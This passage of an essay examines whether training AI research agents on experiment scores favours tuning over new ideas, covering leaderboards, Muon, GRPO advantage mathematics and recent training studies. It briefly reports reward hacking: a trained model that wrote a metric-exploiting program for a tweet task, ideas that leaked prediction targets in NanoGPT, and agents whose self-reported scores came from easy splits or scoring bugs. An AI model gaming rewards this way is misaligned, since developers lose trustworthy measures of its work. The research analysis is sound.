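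This comes close to the definition of research insight used here, since it requires a reason and a prediction that could fail. Diaz-Rodriguez would keep benchmarks as one tool among several. The proposal also has drawbacks, because researchers can explain some methods long before they are useful, while other methods work for years before anyone knows why. Koch and Peterson quote the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who compares preferring methods because they have a theory to searching for lost keys under the street light.

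### Shared data, shared code and a common score

The statistician David Donoho gives the fullest defence of leaderboard culture. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the recent speed of AI research to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on a common task. A researcher can hear about a new result, run the same experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. If it does, others start from the improved version. Donoho explains why all three practices are needed by describing fields that lack one.

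| What is missing | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Researchers have no common basis for comparison | Clinical studies on private patient records |
| Shared code | Nobody can build directly on a rival's method | The Netflix Prize |
| A common task and score | Effort has no shared goal | Exploratory analysis of a public dataset |

Evidence from other sciences gives this some support. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published psychology research in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses reproduced the original results. In a field like that, a researcher who wants to build on a finding may first spend weeks trying to reproduce it.

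Donoho argues from history, without a controlled comparison. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, as Donoho notes, and the fields that adopted common tasks may be those where progress was easiest to measure. But Donoho doesn't treat competition as sufficient. Because a winning entry may be a set of random tweaks that happened to come first, Donoho relies on other researchers to sort lasting advances from lucky ones by examining and reusing the code. On this account, much of the learning happens after the leaderboard has drawn people's attention to an entry.

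### AlexNet

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls this the widely acknowledged starting point of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

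AlexNet closely resembled LeNet, a network from 1989, but its makers had found a way to train it on graphics processors, so they could give it 60 million adjustable weights, compared with LeNet's roughly 10,000. They could also use ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images, far more than earlier datasets offered. Most researchers had lost interest in neural networks by then because they were slow and difficult to train. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around neural networks and doubts that researchers would have changed their minds so soon without a striking result on a test everyone understood.

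Researchers learned much less from the score about why AlexNet worked. Lipton and Steinhardt note that the original paper combined several techniques without ablations, and that later work found some of them unnecessary. They concede that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it, because the experiments were so expensive and the result so important. AlexNet's lead was large enough to show that the approach deserved attention, even without an explanation.

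Donoho doubts that the contest found the best approach. Later work showed that a different design, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's gain. If someone had entered it in 2012, Donoho argues, the money and talent might have gone to that method instead. No one can test this, but it suggests how a leaderboard can rank the best entry first and still narrow a field too early. Paullada and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, later worried that the focus on benchmarks could stunt new ideas.

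### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. As on Kaggle, scores on hidden data decided the prize. According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, teams had improved on Netflix's system by more than 8.5% within 18 months. Reaching 10% took more than another year, and the entry that won in 2009 blended hundreds of models.

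Netflix never deployed the winning blend. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Predicting star ratings more accurately had also become less useful. When Netflix sent DVDs by post, a rating was its main sign of whether a customer had enjoyed a film. By 2012, most customers were streaming, and the company could see what they watched and when they stopped.

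Netflix adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, although critics often cite the case as proof that score-chasing is wasteful. One was a form of matrix factorization, which describes each film and each viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other was a type of neural network. Their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 stars, and a simple weighted average of their predictions had an error of 0.88. Netflix had to rework both methods to handle five billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million. HackerNoon's *Reading Mining Large Streams of User Data for Personalized Recommendations* lists matrix factorization among the contest's technical innovations.

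So the same score rewarded both a compact method that Netflix could use and a huge blend that it couldn't. The prize rules contributed to this by setting a fixed threshold without limiting the number of models or the cost of running them. Once the large improvements had run out, adding more models was therefore a sensible way to reach the threshold.

### The NanoGPT speedrun and Muon

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which AI agents have recently entered too, participants train a small language model until its prediction error on web text falls to 3.28. The fastest training run holds the record, so participants can't win by training for longer. They publish their code, so each new record builds on the last one.

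In October 2024, a new optimizer called Muon made training 1.35 times as fast. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The standard one, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats the weights in a layer as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and adjusts the whole grid at once. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, observed that the usual update to such a matrix is dominated by a few directions, so the layer changes a lot in those and barely at all in others. In mathematical terms, any update matrix G can be written as

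G = U S Vᵀ

where U and Vᵀ hold the directions and S holds a strength for each, called a singular value. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength.

Computing U, S and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead rescales G so that no strength exceeds 1 and then applies a formula five times that changes each strength x to

ax + bx³ + cx⁵

The textbook-like choice a = 2, b = −1.5, c = 0.5 pushes every strength towards 1, but it raises weak ones slowly. Jordan and colleagues searched for better numbers and chose 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. These raise a strength of 0.01 to about 0.70 after five rounds, compared with 0.31 for the simpler choice. The tuned version overshoots and never settles exactly at 1, but this did no harm in their experiments.

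Muon therefore combines an idea about matrices with plain tuning, and it was only one of many changes in the speedrun. The best human run is about 17 times as fast as the script from which Si and colleagues started their search. It would take more than nine successive gains the size of Muon's to produce that speedup, so most of the improvement came from other changes.

Jordan and colleagues also give a reason to trust a contest more than an ordinary paper. Researchers have published many optimizers that they claimed beat AdamW, but hardly anyone uses them, often because the comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. In the speedrun, a new entry has to beat the previous record, which rivals have already tuned. If AdamW could match Muon with better settings, someone could take the record by switching back to AdamW, since each of its steps takes less time. Seven researchers set the next twelve records,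 and all of them kept Muon. This answers Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about unfair comparisons, at least for small models.

In 2024, Jordan and colleagues did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights or how to spread its calculations across a large cluster. Developers have since answered much of this. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a later project to speed up Muon's calculations, lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5, two large Chinese models with downloadable weights, among the models trained with Muon. PyTorch and Optax, two widely used software libraries, include Muon, and NVIDIA has adapted its software for training very large models to support it. This took work because Muon needs the update for a whole layer, which such systems normally divide among many processors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so it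 is hard to judge whether they use Muon.

How much Muon helps at scale is also disputed. Technical notes by another author, also titled *Muon*, report a claim by Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, that Muon needs about half the computation of AdamW. They add that a 2025 audit by Wen and colleagues traced part of this advantage to a poorly tuned AdamW, an instance of the old problem of unfair comparisons recurring outside the contest.

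Muon meets one half of the definition of research insight, since it works far beyond the small model on which it set its record. It falls shorter on the other half, a tested explanation. Jordan and colleagues speculate that Muon helps because it strengthens rare directions that matter for learning. Earlier researchers had tried closely related methods. One group reported in 2022 that its version did worse than a well-tuned older optimizer, and few people noticed. The speedrun's participants contributed a fast version with the details worked out, and a public record that anyone could try to break.

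### From people to trained agents

In all these cases, leaderboards ranked methods that people had developed for their own reasons. Supporters of neural networks kept working on them through years when other methods were easier to train and at least as accurate. If an algorithm had adjusted those researchers towards whatever scored best in 2005, they would probably have moved to something else, and nobody would have entered AlexNet in 2012. Human leaderboards reward success with money and reputation but can't directly change the losers' habits, whereas training a policy on experimental results changes its habits directly, usually within hours or days of the experiment.

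People also decide which contest to enter and when to leave. Netflix's engineers could conclude that predicting star ratings no longer mattered much and work on something else. An agent in training gets its tasks from the developer, and it earns no extra reward for noticing that a task has become pointless.

Many researchers pay less attention to leaderboards than the critics' account implies. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models for their work. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and five had known little or nothing about the leaderboards beforehand. The three who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their results with the best published scores. Eight people, mostly students, are too few to represent a profession, but their answers show that a score can be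 one influence among several for human researchers, whereas a policy trained only on outcomes learns from the score alone.

The other influences include readers and reviewers. DARPA made its contestants disclose their methods, conference reviewers ask authors why something works, and engineers decide whether to adopt it. In the Netflix case, these checks came after the leaderboard and stopped the winning blend from going further. A policy rewarded for accuracy would have received its highest reward for that blend, and training would have made similar blends more likely. The human checks are far from perfect, though. Lipton and Steinhardt describe reviewers who accept weak explanations because the numbers are strong, and Koch and Peterson report that peer review has lost influence in machine learning as benchmarks have gained it.

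The case against leaderboards doesn't fully apply to AI agents either. Human researchers stick to safe variations partly because they need publications and jobs, and companies do so partly because they want dependable returns. A model has no career to protect, and its developer can pay for a thousand experiments that will probably fail, require an ablation before granting any reward, or grade a method on several datasets at once. A language model has also learned from many research papers before this training begins, so it may already tend to explain its choices and run ablations. With a reward based only on the final score, those tendencies last if they help raise the score or if training happens not to change them.

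## Why might a score reward favour tuning over new ideas?

Critics expect a model trained on scores to favour standard techniques. Training usually maximises average reward, so it favours these techniques when new ideas often fail to run or rarely improve the score, even if the best new ideas would score far higher than tuning ever could.

### What the training rule raises

Most training on experimental results uses some form of policy gradient. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy produces a particular attempt a at a task, and let A(a) be the attempt's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected. Yang and colleagues use a rule that, for one-step attempts like theirs, moves the model's weights in the direction

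E[A(a) ∇ log π(a)]

Here E is an average over the policy's attempts, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of attempt a. Each update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Repeated updates raise the policy's average score.

Si and colleagues used a common version called GRPO, in which the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares them with each other. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) gives the advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, as

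Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group spread

Subtracting the group's mean reward makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable, however well the group did overall. Dividing by the spread, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, keeps these changes about the same size whether the scores differ by a lot or a little.

Adding up all attempts of one kind shows what happens to a kind of idea. If the policy proposes it with probability p and its average reward is m, the push towards it is proportional to

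p × (m − group mean) / group spread

The best result this kind of idea can produce matters only through its effect on the average m.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical ideas for improving a training method each earn a reward equal to the accuracy they achieve, or 0 if the run fails. The numbers are loosely based on one of Si and colleagues' tasks, in which the unchanged method scored 0.48.

The tuning idea runs 95% of the time and then scores 0.49, so its average score is 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.466. The new method runs half the time. When it runs, it scores 0.65 in one case out of ten and 0.42 in the others, so its average score is 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.42) = 0.222.

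A researcher with 128 tries who wants the best single result should spend them on the new method. Each try has a 5% chance of scoring 0.65, so the probability of at least one such score is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. Tuning never scores above 0.49, however many tries it gets. But the training rule uses average scores, and tuning's average is more than twice the new method's.

If the policy starts by proposing each idea equally often, a typical group of 128 attempts has a mean of about 0.34 and a spread of about 0.22.

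| Attempt | Score | Expected number in the group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, runs | 0.49 | 60.8 | +0.68 |
| Tuning, fails | 0 | 3.2 | −1.60 |
| New method, runs and pays off | 0.65 | 3.2 | +1.42 |
| New method, runs without paying off | 0.42 | 28.8 | +0.36 |
| New method, fails | 0 | 32.0 | −1.60 |

A score of 0.65 brings the largest advantage, but only about three attempts reach it, while 32 attempts at the new method fail. The average advantage is +0.57 for tuning and −0.57 for the new method, so training shifts the policy towards tuning.

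The shift then reinforces itself, because the group mean rises as tuning becomes more common. Once tuning makes up more than about 81% of proposals, the mean passes 0.42, and a new method that runs and gets its ordinary score is below average. When the new method is down to one proposal in a hundred, only about 6% of groups contain a score of 0.65, so the algorithm rarely has a success to reinforce.

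Real ideas can have roughly this pattern of scores. When Si and colleagues ran evolutionary search on the same task, GPT-5's tuning ideas averaged 45.0% accuracy and its algorithmic ideas 44.5%, but the best tuning idea reached 50.2% and the best algorithmic one 60.0%. Part of the gap between the best scores arises because 95% of GPT-5's ideas were algorithmic, and a larger set tends to have a higher maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a counterexample, since its best tuning idea reached 69.4%, higher than any algorithmic idea in the experiment.

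### Failure to run and rarity of payoff

The new method averages less than tuning because its attempts often fail and the runs it completes rarely score high. Either problem alone would be enough to keep it behind. If it ran as reliably as tuning, its average would rise to 0.421, still below tuning's 0.466. Even then, it would have to score high in about three runs out of ten, instead of one, to overtake tuning. If every completed run scored 0.65 but half the attempts still failed, the average would be only 0.325.

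Failures matter even more when all working solutions earn similar rewards. In Si and colleagues' task based on the NanoGPT speedrun, the reward was 1 divided by the prediction error. The unchanged program would earn 0.307 and the best idea from their evolutionary search 0.318, while a failed run earned 0. A failure therefore lowered the reward about 27 times as much as the best idea raised it. Si and colleagues also found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them ran successfully less often, which may help explain why their trained model converged on simple ones.

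The right remedy depends on which cause dominates. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave language models a summary of these results and asked them to choose a follow-up. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective, noting that over 90% of ideas ran. GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the program that carries out the ideas, as the original researchers had, noting that complex ideas ran less often. In the worked example, a better program would not be enough, because tuning would still have the higher average. It would be enough if the new method succeeded in four runs out of ten.

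Many training systems run attempts in parallel and update the model as results arrive, which also biases training towards fast experiments. Yang and colleagues point out that an action's share of the updates is then proportional to its probability divided by its running time. If the model is equally likely to try a regression that takes ten seconds and a neural network that takes 1,000, the regression contributes 100 times as many updates. They correct this by multiplying each update by the running time. They also give partial credit for completed stages, because otherwise a program that fails while saving its answers would score no higher than one that can't load the data.

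### What a single score leaves out

A score doesn't show why a result occurred. Suppose an agent changes the loss function, the learning rate and the data order in one attempt, and accuracy rises even though the new learning rate reduced it. All three changes receive the same advantage, so training makes the harmful one more probable too. Over many attempts with different combinations, such errors tend to cancel out, but the model learns only which changes go with higher scores.

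An ablation would separate the effects of the three changes, but it uses up experiments, and removing a useful part lowers the score. An outcome reward therefore encourages an ablation only if the agent later uses what it learned to get a better final result. This is more likely in long runs than in single attempts, where the agent has no chance to act on the finding. Si and colleagues suggest training on information from the experiments that is richer than a single number.

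The model also can't learn from a score which task to choose when the developer has already chosen it. Training on many tasks doesn't fix this, because GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same task. If attempts at a trivial task average 0.9 and attempts at an important one average 0.3, subtracting each group's mean leaves an average advantage of zero for both. *Eliciting Research Taste* treats choice of direction as a separate training target.

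### Selecting lucky scores

An agent that keeps the highest of many validation scores selects partly for luck, as companies did when they chose among private versions on Chatbot Arena. If 100 candidates are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest score will be too high by about 0.0125 on average, or 2.5 standard deviations. With only five candidates, it will be too high by about 0.006. An agent that tries many quick variants will therefore see more false progress than one that tests a few ideas that take longer to test.

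Choosing the best of several noisy scores affects training only if the reward includes the chosen score. When each attempt is a single experiment, good and bad luck average out over many updates. But if an attempt contains 100 experiments and the reward is the best validation score among them, training encourages the agent to run more variants. Scoring the chosen solution on separate data removes that incentive.

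*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much validation scores mislead agents on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite. The agents used several search methods and relied on validation scores both to guide the search and to choose the final solution. Choosing the final solution by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. For AIDE, the tree-search program from the original MLE-bench tests, validation scores kept improving over 24 hours while test performance levelled off and fell slightly.

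The 9 to 13 points overstate the loss from bad choices, because the highest test score is also partly luck. For the two methods that explored most widely, using test scores during the search as well as for the final choice brought no further benefit, since the agents had already found better solutions and failed to pick them.

Toledo and colleagues called the gap overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a different diagnosis. It notes that the earlier agents had split the data and reported their scores themselves, so some solutions won because of an easy split or a bug in the scoring code. In the new system, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data and used another hidden portion to make the final choice.

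With this change, the agent's average position on Kaggle's leaderboards rose from the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 76.0th after 72 hours. Without it, the agent stayed near the 57th. Choosing the final solution with the data that guided the search worked almost as well as using unseen data, so the agents had memorised little. A developer can therefore remove much of this problem with a consistent test that the agent can't alter, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

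### Rewarding the best attempt

If the average is the wrong target, a developer can train on the maximum instead. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) defines an objective for continuous scores called max@k, the expected value of the highest reward among k attempts:

max@k = E[max(r₁, …, rₖ)]

With k = 1, this is the ordinary average. For the two ideas in the worked example, the ranking reverses at k = 8:

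| Attempts (k) | All tuning | All new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.436 |
| 8 | 0.490 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.490 | 0.549 |
| 128 | 0.490 | 0.650 |

A mixture of one tuning attempt and seven attempts at the new method does better still, with an expected maximum of 0.536, because the tuning attempt provides a fallback when the other seven score poorly. So this objective, unlike an average-score reward, encourages the policy to keep both ideas.

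In the simplest case, each attempt succeeds with probability w or fails, and at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ. A small increase in w raises this probability by k(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With k = 8, the factor is 5.6 for an idea that succeeds 5% of the time and 0.06 for one that succeeds half the time. Training to raise this probability therefore mostly reinforces rare successes and has little effect on what the model already does reliably.

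Best-of-k training has its own difficulties. *RSPO* (2025) describes a "hitchhiking" problem, in which a poor attempt gets credit because a good one was in the same set of k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a new way of calculating advantages to make training more stable. The highest score also depends partly on luck. If two ideas have the same true average, the one with noisier scores will have the higher expected maximum, so a developer would need to rerun apparent winners before rewarding them.

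Another approach gives high scores exponentially more weight. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, present a system called TTT-Discover that trains a model on a single problem in order to find one excellent solution. For a given starting point, it maximises

log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the same objective divided by β, a form that approaches the average reward as β approaches 0 and the maximum as β grows. In the worked example, the new method overtakes tuning at a β of about 17.5. At β = 20, an attempt that scores 0.65 has about 25 times the weight of one that scores 0.49. A large β can make early training unstable, while a small one gives too little weight to the tiny improvements that remain later, so TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes.

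The system also starts many attempts from good earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested each part of the system on a contest to write fast code for a graphics processor. Every version had the same number of attempts. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest code (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |
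| Exponential, constant β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adjusted β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Training on the average reward was hardly better than no training, as the critics' argument implies. The exponential objective made a large difference, but only when the system could build on earlier solutions. These results come from one contest, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning could have improved the weaker versions.

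A search can reach a higher maximum score without finding a new idea. The contest's organisers judged that the winning code used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries and carried it out better. TTT-Discover also discards the trained model once it has a solution, so these results don't show that the objective would produce a better researcher for other problems.

Some developers try to preserve variety directly. *MIPS* (2026) trains a policy to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. On a test grid with four rewarding regions, two other methods each settled on one region, while MIPS covered all four. The same principle, applied to the average scores in the worked example, would lead the policy to propose the new method about a third of the time. *REI* (2026) corrects for imbalances in reward between families of methods, so that a few successful families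 don't dominate.

### Varied tasks and hard tasks

Defenders also propose changing the tasks. A model trained on one problem can learn which idea works there and repeat it, but with thousands of different problems it has to respond to each one. Generating problems automatically makes this practical. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) uses a strong model to build tasks from public datasets, though it then trains agents on examples of good work rather than on scores. Zhou and colleagues compared models on 64 of their artificial tasks and found that stronger models generally won. This suggests that such tasks measure skill, but it doesn't show which kind.

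Training on varied tasks discourages tricks that suit only one dataset. But if averaging five networks raises the score on all 1,000 training tasks, a model would be rewarded whenever it did so.

Harder tasks may do more to encourage new ideas, because insight can be the easiest way to a high score once standard techniques have run out. Suppose the developer in the worked example rewarded only scores above 0.50. Tuning would then earn nothing, while the new method would earn something in 5% of attempts, so the same training rule would favour the new method. The current record in the NanoGPT speedrun is a similar threshold. However, if the policy rarely proposes the new method, most groups will contain no attempt above the threshold. Every advantage in those groups is then zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

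*FML-bench* compared six agents on 18 machine learning problems and found some evidence that the best strategy depends on the task. A simple hill-climber, which always builds on its best solution so far, nearly matched the best tree search. Hill-climbing tended to do better on problems with many ways to improve, and broader search on problems with few. An agent that switched to broader search when progress stalled beat all six. However, the variety of an agent's solutions was not significantly associated with its final score, so variety alone may not be worth rewarding. The experiments did not train agents on scores, and broad search can succeed by trying many known techniques rather than new ideas.

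### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, creates new abilities or only improves existing ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but worse when both had many. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The team checked samples of the reasoning by hand and found that lucky guesses didn't explain the original models' successes. Training a model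 to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did extend what it could solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 percentage points from training when it had one attempt, but lost 3.4 when it had 64.

This kind of sharpening could do more harm than good in scientific discovery, since a researcher needs an idea to work only once. Later studies complicate the conclusion, though. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether making an untrained model's likely answers even likelier would reproduce the effect of training, and found no consistent gain on hard competition problems. They then let the untrained model write, but replaced its next word or word fragment wherever the trained model's first choice differed. Replacing about 4% of the text this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training.

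The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So training had improved a small number of decisions, and that improvement did not require the loss of variety.

Agents that use tools may benefit more from reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions, and the original model solved 77. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same practice questions solved only 73. On mathematics without the tool, the original model and the one trained with reinforcement learning both solved 84.

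Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities when a task requires a chain of steps. The evidence is thin. After training, the model solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly made the model favour strategies it already had, especially in how it used the information it found.

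The choice of training problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary training left models slightly worse on average than the originals when given 256 attempts, while a curriculum designed around the limits of what they could solve made them better. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that training sharpens skills a model already has and may add new ones on problems it can almost solve.

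A research agent could gain from sharpening alone. If practice made the new method in the worked example run 95% of the time instead of 50%, each attempt's chance of scoring 0.65 would rise from 5% to 9.5%. But under an average-score reward, the policy would probably shift to tuning before it had practised the new method enough to reach that 95%.

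## What happened when models were trained on experiment scores?

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models on the results of machine learning experiments. If training on average scores works as described above, these models should write more programs that run, use standard techniques more often, and rarely come up with better ideas than the best they could produce before training. Most published results fit that pattern. Some teams also found that training on a few tasks improved performance on others.

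### One small model and twelve Kaggle tasks

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks until its reward stopped rising. This took one to three days on eight graphics processors. The model had 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) for its whole answer, so it could write only short programs.

Yang and colleagues gave programs partial credit for the stages they completed. A second copy of the model, which was not being trained, inserted print statements into each program, and the grader looked for the printed messages. If the model being trained had inserted the print statements itself, it could have learned to print the messages without doing the work. Without partial credit, average scores rose more slowly, and one run on a task with photographs of diseased plants never produced a valid solution.

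In half of the attempts, the prompt also contained an earlier program with its output and asked for an improvement. Compared with always starting from scratch, this gave better final results on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 8% on average.

Yang and colleagues compared the best of 128 programs from each trained copy with the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had worked on each task inside AIDE without any training. The trained copies did 22% better on average. Seven of the tasks show how much this varied:

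| Task | Better score | Qwen2.5-3B in AIDE, untrained | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE | Qwen2.5-3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Identify the author of a horror story | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.404 |
| Predict which chatbot answer people prefer | Lower | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.081 |
| Find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
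| Predict successful pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Grade school essays | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Match phrases from patents | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |

The 22% figure is an average of relative changes, so it mixes gains in accuracy with reductions in error. The four tasks scored by error account for about three quarters of the total. One of them is the chatbot contest, where the drop from 2.211 to 1.081 counts as a 51% improvement. But a program that assigned a probability of one third to each possible outcome (either answer wins, or a tie) would score 1.099. Claude's programs did much worse than this, and the trained model's best program did only slightly better.

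The comparison also favours the trained model because its reward came from the test grader, and Yang and colleagues used the same grader to pick the best of its final 128 programs, while AIDE had to choose by validation score. Still, training helped the small model, which beat its untrained version on all 12 tasks.

### What the trained programs contained

Yang and colleagues' examples are ordinary feature engineering. For the chatbot contest, the model first proposed using the difference in length between the two answers. Later in training, it added the differences in word count and average word length. These features might reflect a real preference among voters, such as one for long answers. But the programs never test this, and a score so close to guessing suggests that the features explained little.

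Training also made the model favour programs that finish quickly, such as logistic regression. It switched to gradient boosting, which is slower but more accurate, only after Yang and colleagues corrected for running time.

On the tweet task, one training run ended with a program that used no machine learning. The contest scores a predicted phrase by its Jaccard similarity to the correct one, the number of words the two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The model copied this formula into its program and searched each test tweet for the phrase with the best value. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of credit for intermediate stages. The model often failed to load the training data, so writing a program that ignored the data was an easy way to get a positive reward.

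This is a worse outcome than leaderboard grinding, since tuning and feature engineering at least fit a model to data. The developers could repair the reward in this case, but they had no comparable repair for the word counts, which were a legitimate way to raise the score.

### Evolutionary search on two research problems

Kaggle tasks may offer little room for new methods. Si and colleagues chose two problems where new training algorithms and network designs could matter, and applied both evolutionary search and training to each.

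In the mathematics problem, a program uses GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the starting version reaches 48.0% accuracy. In the other problem, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a program has 25 minutes to train a small language model, and the starting version reaches a prediction error of 3.255. Early on, several proposed changes to the second program gave the network access to the words it was meant to predict, so Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation code to reveal one word fragment at a time.

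The language model being tested described each idea in words. An automatic system then wrote up to ten versions of the code in parallel, ran the first that fitted the existing program and returned the score. In the search experiments, the model came up with the first round of ideas from scratch. In later rounds, it was asked either to combine ideas that had beaten the starting program or to propose something different from a sample of earlier ideas. The search began with equal numbers of each request and gradually shifted towards combinations.

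A separate language model labelled each idea as tuning if it only required changing the program's existing settings, and as algorithmic if it needed new code.

| Model | Algorithmic ideas, mathematics | Best tuning / best algorithmic accuracy | Algorithmic ideas, NanoGPT | Best tuning / best algorithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 69.4% / 67.4% | 68.7% | 3.208 / 3.208 |
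| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 50.2% / 60.0% | 84.6% | 3.195 / 3.170 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.3% | 50.4% / 61.6% | 91.3% | 3.147 / 3.141 |

Most ideas from all three models were algorithmic, so searching for a high score did not limit them to tuning. The search also made use of earlier results, since the best idea from three rounds of 80 by GPT-5 was better than the best of 240 independent ones. However, only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds. The other two models soon levelled off.

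You can't tell much from the labels about how much insight an idea contains. The idea with the best NanoGPT result, from Opus, is labeled algorithmic. It made some layers wider, added connections that skip layers, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. It also changed the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.00168 and the warm-up period from 256 steps to 173. This looks like a long series of small adjustments to known components. Opus's best pure tuning idea scored within 0.006 of it.

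Sonnet's search found that a simpler training rule, without two of GRPO's standard parts, worked better in this setup. Sonnet then refined the numerical settings and reached 69.4% in the second round, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. The idea counted as tuning because the starting program already offered the simpler rule as a setting. But learning that two parts of a popular algorithm were unnecessary here is arguably more informative than adding another part, although nobody tested whether the finding holds elsewhere.

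A low score doesn't show that an idea is bad in general. Sonnet proposed rewarding answers for differing from others in their group, and Si and colleagues noticed a similar idea in a recent research paper. One version reached only 19.2% accuracy. A single implementation on one small problem is weak evidence against the idea, but a model trained on the score would learn to avoid the idea.

### Training on the same two problems

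Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. For each problem, the model received one fixed prompt containing the starting program and asking for improvements. It proposed 256 ideas per round for mathematics and 128 for NanoGPT. Each NanoGPT experiment needed eight graphics processors, so one round could occupy 1,024 of them.

On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. On NanoGPT, it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend on either problem.

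The gains in the average are also less impressive than they look, because failed runs count as zero. An idea that matches the starting NanoGPT program scores 0.307. If every working idea scored that, the rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. So fewer failures could explain the entire rise, even if the working ideas got no better. On mathematics, the final average was still below the 0.48 that the unchanged program would have scored.

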